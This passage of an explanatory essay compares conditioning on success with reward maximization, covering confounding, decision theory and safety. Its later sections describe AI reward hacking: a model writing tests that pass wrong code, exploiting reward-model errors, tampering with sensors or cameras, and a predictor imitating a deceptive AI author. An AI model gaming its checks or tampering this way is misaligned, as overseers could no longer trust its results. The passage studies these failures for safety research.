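A confounded model's own actions can also lead it to make wrong predictions at run time. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices and results, but not the prize's location, opens each box half the time. Whichever box it opens, it then predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert never opened the wrong one, but the true chance is one half. Nothing in this example is random after the choice, so deterministic dynamics don't prevent confounding.

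Over several steps, the error affects later choices. Ortega and colleagues simulate five arms, of which the best gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know the best arm picks arm 3 and gets no reward. If it treats its own pick as though the expert had made it, its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%. If it treats the pick as an intervention and learns only from the missing reward, the probability falls to 7.7%. In their sample runs of 20 rounds, two of the three imitators that conditioned on their own actions settled on a wrong arm, while all three that intervened moved towards the best one.

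Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to goal-conditioned and return-conditioned policies. The user chooses which goal to request, but the model treats the request as evidence about the hidden task. They make a similar point about language models, whose training text comes from people who knew things the model can't observe. When such a model continues its own text, it can treat an earlier guess as evidence, as if a person with that knowledge had written it.

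### Evidential and causal rules over many steps

Philosophers have long debated whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence. *Evidential decision theory* rates an action by the outcomes to expect given the news that one takes it. *Causal decision theory* rates it by the outcomes of intervening. With h for the hidden state, the two values of an action are

evidential: sum over h of P(h | a) × E[utility | h, a]

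causal: sum over h of P(h) × E[utility | h, a]

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend both to agents that act repeatedly. They find two evidential rules and one causal rule, which differ in the belief about h that the agent uses to predict its next observation:

| Rule | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(h given the history and the next action) |
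| Policy-evidential | P(h given the history and the whole future policy) |
| Causal | P(h given the history) |

A parasite example separates the two evidential rules. The parasite makes people want to pet cats, and an agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it before the agent might meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten, takes that plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't update on its refusal until it meets the kitten, so it sees the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten. The causal rule doesn't split into action and policy versions, because a planned intervention provides no evidence.

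A success-conditioned predictor is closest to the action-evidential rule because it weights each action by P(success | history, action), which includes whatever the action reveals about the hidden state. Unlike the rule, it samples actions in proportion to these weights instead of taking the best one, and it assumes that the behaviour policy, rather than the agent's own future policy, will choose the later actions. Applied to the doctor's records, the action-evidential rule leads to treating no one, the causal rule to treating everyone, and the predictor to treating 43% of patients.

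An evidentialist can fairly object to this use of the records. If a program can't see severity, its decision to treat carries no information about severity, so its P(severe | I treat) is 0.5 and evidential theory also recommends treating everyone. The mistake is to apply the doctor's correlations to a different decision maker. This objection resembles the "tickle" defence, which holds that an agent who knows her own motives learns nothing more from her choice. *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (Eells and Sober) defends evidential theory in cases with a common cause. However, *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) shows that the reconciliation has limits, since a recent version gives no resolute answer in some problems where each choice makes the other look better.

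The objection defends the theory but not the predictor, which has only the doctor's statistics and no model of its own ignorance. Even the causal rule needs such a model. Everitt and colleagues let all three agents treat *past* actions as evidence because they assume that the hidden state influences what the agent does, as the parasite would. In the five-arm example, the hidden state has no such influence, so a causal agent that used the expert's habits as a model of its own would make the imitator's mistake one step later.

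An agent can also be right to treat its own action as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, which holds a thousand dollars, untouched. Evidential agents take only the closed box and usually get the million, while causal agents take both and usually get only the thousand. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory does better in every problem.

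### What an accurate predictor lacks as a controller

A prediction can be accurate and unconfounded and still lead to bad decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that has given all its end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only those patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit.

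Suppose, for illustration, that slow-growing tumours have a six-month survival rate of 70% with or without treatment, and fast-growing ones have a rate of 40% with treatment and 20% without. If the groups are equal in size, a new policy that stops treating fast-growing tumours lowers overall survival from 55% to 45%. Yet the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half, rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a model whose probabilities match the observed rates both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because matching both times means that deployment didn't change the outcomes.

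The model predicted survival under the old policy, but the hospital needed to compare policies. To do that, a controller holds the environment's interventional probabilities fixed and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. It needs both the interventional probabilities and the search. If it searched using the doctor's observed rates instead, it would choose to treat no one.

The search must also predict later actions under the improved policy. Suppose an operation saves 75% of patients, while a drug saves 90% if someone adjusts the dose after a week and 50% otherwise. Doctors adjusted the dose only 20% of the time, so the drug's recorded survival rate is 58%. Predictions based on these records will correctly show a higher survival rate for the operation, but a hospital that will adjust every dose should choose the drug.

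### Whether context or randomized data close the gap

The best argument for using a predictor anyway is that observation and intervention often agree. If the model's inputs include everything that influenced the demonstrator, an action provides no further information about hidden causes. Everitt and colleagues prove that the action-evidential and causal rules coincide when there is only one possible hidden state. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect little harm when observations are rich enough to identify the task.

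Observations may have to be very accurate to be rich enough, though. Suppose the blind model sees a blood test that indicates severity correctly 95% of the time. Among patients who test mild, recorded survival is still 84% with treatment and 90% without it, but treating all of them would save 93% and treating none would save 87%. The recorded rates are misleading because severe patients are a small part of this group but nearly a third of those the doctor treats in it. The test would have to be about 98% accurate before recorded survival was higher with treatment. Conditioning on survival with the 95% test saves 73.1% of patients, which is much better than 67.5% but still less than the doctor saves.

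*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) notes that randomized data are free of hidden confounding because the experimenter controls how actions are chosen. If a coin decided who got treatment, the recorded rates would equal the interventional ones, 77.5% and 60%. The blind model's own decisions would also avoid confounding, since they can't depend on severity. If it kept retraining on only its latest patients, it would treat more than 99% of them after 20 more rounds, but many patients would die for lack of treatment along the way.

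Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the agent acts and an expert who knows the hidden facts then says what they would have done. Recorded demonstrations can't supply this feedback, no matter how many the same demonstrator provides. Once the agent departs from the recorded action, the rest of that episode no longer applies, and another episode that begins with the agent's action may come from a different hidden task.

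Randomization also doesn't close the other two gaps. Conditioning once on survival in the coin-flip trial raises the treated share from 50% to 56% and survival from 68.75% to 69.9%, while treating everyone would raise survival to 77.5%. In the drug example, if a trial randomized both the first treatment and the dose adjustment, the drug's survival rate would be 70%, still below the operation's 75%. Survival on the drug would be 90% with an adjustment and 50% without, which is enough information to do better, but using it requires choosing the best follow-up first and then comparing the drug with the operation.

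## Whether success-conditioned predictors are safer or more reckless

A policy can improve on its data and still be dangerous if it sometimes fails badly or if the success label rewards the wrong thing. Some researchers expect a predictor conditioned on success to avoid dangers that a maximizer would seek out, while others expect it to create new ones. The risk depends largely on how rare success is and how often someone repeats the conditioning.

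### The argument that conditioning is safer

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) compares two ways of generating a picture of a cat. One is to adjust an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat, which produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. The other is to ask a model trained on captioned images for one with the caption "cat", which produces a normal-looking cat.

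Marks suggests that an agent that maximizes a score may find bizarre behaviour that scores well, while a model that imitates high-scoring people does what such people tend to do. If the people in the data never knock over vases, the model probably won't either, even if knocking them over doesn't affect the score. Marks describes this reasoning as suggestive and is not very confident in all of it.

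Together with Russo's results, it gives an argument with four premises:

- The success-conditioned policy stays near behaviour that people have already observed.
- If the label is faithful and the conditioning is exact, the policy's expected return cannot fall below the behaviour policy's.
- When conditioning fails, it fails by barely changing the policy.
- A maximizer seeks out errors in its reward or its value estimates.

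There is good evidence that maximizers exploit errors in the reward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where it could write its own test function and make it pass any solution. After training, 49.8% of its responses combined such a test function with a wrong solution. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how a language model can also learn to exploit the mistakes of a learned reward model.

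Errors in value estimates have a similar effect. In the earlier example with 100 equally bad gambles, a maximizer would always choose the one whose estimate happens to be highest. Conditioning on a faithful label using the same data would raise that gamble's share from 1% to only about 1.5%.

### How far one round can move a policy

Bayes' rule makes the claim about staying near observed behaviour precise. Since no action can succeed more than 100% of the time,

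π+(a | s) ≤ π0(a | s) / P(success | s)

If 30% of episodes succeed from a given state, one round of conditioning on success can make an action there at most 3.3 times as probable, whereas maximization has no such limit. In a deterministic setting such as text generation, the limit on conditioning also applies to complete outputs. A way of fooling the grader that appears in one output in a million would appear in at most one in 300,000 after conditioning.

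The limit becomes weaker as success becomes rarer. Suppose a factory's operators disable the emissions sensor in one month out of 1,000, and the disabled sensor reads zero. In normal months, the reading falls by at least 10% with probability 0.3, by at least half with probability 0.01, and to zero with probability 0.0001. A developer trains a model on these records and conditions it on a low reading.

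| Definition of success | Success rate in the records | Share of months with the sensor disabled, after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Reading down by at least 10% | 30.1% | 0.3% |
| Reading down by at least half | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| Reading of zero | 0.11% | 90.9% |

A maximizer rewarded for low readings would disable the sensor every time once it had learned that doing so lowers the reading. Conditioning on a modest improvement is much safer than maximizing, but conditioning on a zero reading is almost as bad. The developer therefore has to know how unusual the requested outcome is in the training data before relying on the predictor to stay close to that data.

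### Where the guarantee stops

The claim that conditioning can't reduce the expected return depends on how success is labelled and on the data. It fails when a high success threshold favours volatile actions, or when hidden causes distort the records, as they did in the doctor's case. In such cases, conditioning can also change the policy a great deal, as it does in the running gamble example when only a payoff of 1 counts as success.

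The success label may also come from a model that makes mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in which a trained reward model picks the outputs to imitate. A bad output that the reward model mistakenly scores highly then counts as a success. Conditioning can therefore exploit errors in the reward too, though one round does so only within the limit above.

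Approximation also weakens the argument. The training loss measures how well a model predicts the actions in successful episodes, but not how it spreads the rest of its probability over other actions. A model with an excess loss of 0.02 per episode could take an action that never appears in the successes in about 2% of episodes. If that action has a reward of −100, it lowers the expected return by about 2, which is more than the return of 1 from a success.

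A commenter on Marks's post also pointed out that imitators can behave erratically in unfamiliar states. If the people in the data always kept well away from the vase, the model has no examples of how to act when it accidentally gets close. Marks agrees that this is a problem, but notes that image and text models often produce normal-looking output even when given nonsense. He considers this weak evidence that imitators would at least fail predictably.

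Repeated refitting does not keep the policy close to the original, because each round only keeps the new policy close to the previous one. Suppose an exploit that always succeeds starts as one output in a million, while honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. The exploit makes up more than half of the outputs after 12 rounds and more than 99% after 16.

Marks anticipated that repetition could make reward hacking look normal, but expected this to happen slowly enough for people to intervene. The same reader replied that one extreme reward could change the agent's behaviour immediately. If scores have always been around 100 and the agent suddenly gets 10,000, it may start treating a high score as one near 10,000. Marks answered with an example in which the agent's memory holds 10,000 episodes, one of them a hack with a record score. If the program conditions on a score in the top 5%, 499 of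 the 500 matching episodes are normal, so a model that always hacked would predict them badly.

For exact conditioning, Marks is right about the first round, as long as the program sets the threshold from the stored episodes. If the program required the record score, the hack would be the only match and the agent would copy it immediately. In later rounds, hacks spread faster than Marks's argument suggests. If each round replaces the memory with new episodes and retrains the model fully, the share of hacks rises to 0.2%, then 4%, then 80%, then 100%.

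Marks suggests always drawing half of the training data from the original human episodes. In this example, that changes the sequence to 0.2%, 2%, 20% and 100%. This gives people only a little more time, because the human episodes no longer count once there are enough hacks to fill the top 5%. Taking smaller training steps would also slow the change, as would having a person inspect the highest-scoring episodes and remove the hacks.

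### When failure is much worse than a missed success

The main argument that conditioning on success is reckless is that a yes-or-no label doesn't record how bad a failure is. Suppose the behaviour policy takes actions A and B equally often, and success is worth 1. Action A succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise returns 0. Action B succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise returns −100. B succeeds more often, but its expected return is −4.05, compared with 0.9 for A.

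| Rule | Share of B | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 50% | −1.575 |
| Condition on success | 51.4% | −1.642 |
| Condition on a faithful label | 48.7% | −1.513 |
| Maximize the success rate | 100% | −4.050 |
| Maximize expected return | 0% | 0.900 |

Plain conditioning favors B because B fails less often. It would choose B just as often if the penalty for a failure were a million. An expected-return maximizer switches to A once the penalty for B's failures exceeds 1.

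Under a faithful label, A ranks first. Rescaling the returns so that −100 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1 gives A a success rate of 0.999 and B one of 0.95. But the new policy still takes B 48.7% of the time, and would do so even if B's failures returned −1,000,000, because the rescaling always sets the worst outcome to 0. An action that succeeds 95% of the time therefore has a rescaled average of at least 0.95, however bad the other 5% is.

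The guarantee for faithful labels holds in this example, since the average return rises from −1.575 to −1.513. But the guarantee isn't reassuring when the behaviour policy was already taking B half the time. Repeating the update would bring A's share to 99% after 92 rounds. With 1,000 new episodes per round, the agent would incur about 690 losses of 100 before reaching that share.

The table also shows that an agent that maximizes the success rate always takes B and does much worse than one that conditions on success, so this objection doesn't simply favour maximizing. Expected-return maximization avoids B only because its reward reflects how bad failure is. A pass-or-fail score removes that information for both methods, and maximizing then does more harm because it always chooses the action most likely to pass.

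How often the demonstrators took B also matters. If careful demonstrators took it once in 1,000 episodes, one round of plain conditioning would raise its share only to 0.106%. This policy is safe because the demonstrators were careful, since conditioning on success still makes B more likely. If the conditioning were repeated, B would become the more common action after 128 rounds.

### Extreme requests and unusual worlds

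Conditioning can also change what a predictor infers about facts settled before it acts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" will record, where the cameras are whatever process collects its training data. Given an observation, an ideal predictor of this kind infers which states of the world could have produced it, then predicts what else one would see in those worlds.

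The user can condition only on observations, not on facts. In an example that Hubinger and colleagues take from earlier work, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. The futures in which the camera still shows the diamond include some in which a thief has stolen it and put a screen displaying it in front of the camera. As with the factory's sensor, tampering accounts for a larger share of these futures when the diamond is less likely to have stayed in the vault.

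Their main concern is that a predictor asked for an impressive output may infer that its author is dangerous. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Similarly, if a user asks for a complete solution to making AI safe, dated one year from now, the predictor may infer that a deceptive AI wrote the document to manipulate its readers, and then predict what that AI would have written. This could be harmful even if the predictor is less capable than the AI it imitates and its training data includes no output from such a system.

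Suppose, for illustration, that a genuine solution has a probability of one in 10,000 and a manipulative imitation one in 1,000. If we condition on the document looking like a solution, the probability that it is an imitation rises to 91%, even though both were very unlikely beforehand. The concern therefore depends on the relative probabilities the predictor assigns to two kinds of improbable event, which nobody can infer from its ordinary predictions.

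Some strange inferences are harmless. A predictor asked for a definitive textbook on AI safety might infer that the book is an April Fools' joke and produce a parody. Hubinger and colleagues suggest ruling this out by adding observations, such as reviews and news reports from reliable sources. In the factory example, a second sensor that fails independently would reduce the probability that a zero reading is false from 91% to about 1%. It would help much less if the same person could disable both sensors, and a manipulative author might be able to fake the reviews.

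There is little direct evidence that models reason this way. Hubinger and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3.5 continued an essay about the future of AI and, at the end, attributed it to "an AI writer". They note that fine-tuning may have biased the model towards this answer. When they asked about the author at the beginning of the essay, the model gave a person's name, Sophia.

Hubinger and colleagues still consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of such models. They propose asking for work that humans could plausibly have produced, preferably in a world without powerful AI. Their endorsement doesn't cover letting a predictor choose actions directly. A program that picks whatever action leads to the most happy people on camera could end up with people who only look happy. *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good*, an earlier blog post,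 similarly favors conditioning on human ratings over reinforcement learning from human feedback for the language models of its time, but finds no clear winner for agents that act in the real world.

An expected-return maximizer holds its beliefs about the present fixed and estimates what each action would cause, so it doesn't infer that the world is unusual just because it is aiming for a high return. But if its reward depends on the camera image, it still has an incentive to tamper with the camera.

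### What experiments have compared

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, come closest to testing the two methods against each other. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths and coding problems whose prompts leaked the answers. In the maths problems, for example, the answer was disguised as a problem ID.

In one version, they left reinforcement learning running. In another, they stopped it early, after 10 steps on maths and 20 on code, before the model relied almost entirely on the leaks. They then sampled answers to the training problems, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on a random selection of them. A third version also used their detection method, GRIFT, to remove suspicious answers. GRIFT groups answers by how training on each one would change the model, and a stronger language model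 inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacks.

"True accuracy" in the table counts only answers that stay correct when the researchers replace the leaked answer with a wrong one. The other columns show accuracy when the leak is present. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Maths, true accuracy | Maths, with leak | Code, true accuracy | Code, with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
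| Early checkpoint | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 |
| Reinforcement learning left running | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 |
| Imitate correct answers | 32.0 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 54.6 |
| Imitate correct answers that pass GRIFT | 37.1 | 45.7 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without leaks | 48.4 | – | 36.5 | – |

On maths, continued reinforcement learning destroyed most of the model's real ability, while imitation left it close to its starting level. On code, imitation made the model less dependent on the leaks than continued reinforcement learning did, but reduced true accuracy by about as much. In a further test on multiple-choice logic questions, which a model can get right by guessing, imitation raised accuracy from 45.6% to 48.3% and continued reinforcement learning lowered it to 44.3%.

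These results support stopping reinforcement learning early and imitating successes when a grader has a loophole, at least for this model and these tasks. They don't show that conditioning is safer in itself, because the imitation arm started from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning and ran for only one round, while the other arm kept optimizing. More rounds of imitation would probably also have taught the model to use the leaks, since an answer copied from the prompt always counts as correct. Defining success better, with GRIFT's filter, added 7.4 points of true accuracy to imitation on code, while imitation and continued reinforcement learning differed by only 0.3 points.

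Imitation can also introduce exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that separately scores whether a program passes its tests and whether its mathematics is correct. They found that a model can learn to hack when as little as 1% of the examples it imitates contain hacking, and that the behaviour returns during later reinforcement learning. Developers could therefore introduce an exploit through imitation and then amplify it through reinforcement learning.

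Removing every hack from the training data may not be enough to prevent hacking. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, generated solutions to coding problems using a prompt that encouraged hacking, then kept 146 that didn't hack. They checked the solutions with a language model and examined many by hand. When they trained models on these solutions without the original prompt, every model they tested hacked more than it did after training with the prompt left in. Compared with before this training, GPT-4o hacked more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less.

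This probably happened because the solutions include the model's reasoning. About half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and 32% included an intention to pass the tests, even though the final code was honest. The solutions were labelled only by outcome, so training also reinforced the reasoning that led to it. Training on the answers without the reasoning would test this explanation, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. The result doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee, because the examples came from the prompted model, while the trained model had to work without the prompt. Staying close to observed behaviour is safe only if that behaviour, including the reasoning, was safe.

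A fairer comparison would give both methods the same starting model and flawed score, and let them move the same distance from the original policy. Research on *best-of-N* sampling, which generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, comes closer to this. The method is much like conditioning on a score in the top 1/N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that the method's KL divergence from the original model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16.

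According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), best-of-N often wins more comparisons for a given KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But it exploits errors in the score when N is large. If one output in 10,000 fools the scorer completely, best-of-10 would select such an output 0.1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 would select one 63% of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites a result that best-of-N becomes equivalent to KL-constrained reinforcement learning in the limit. This suggests that how far a method moves the policy matters more for safety than whether it conditions or maximizes.

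Matching the average distance would still not test rare, severe failures or repeated rounds. Marks proposed experiments that would cover repetition, using simple environments with known exploits. In one such environment, a simulated garden, an agent can score points by putting a bucket on its head instead of watering the tomatoes. The experiments would compare repeatedly retrained imitators with agents fine-tuned under a KL penalty, and record how long each exploit takes to appear and how suddenly it spreads.
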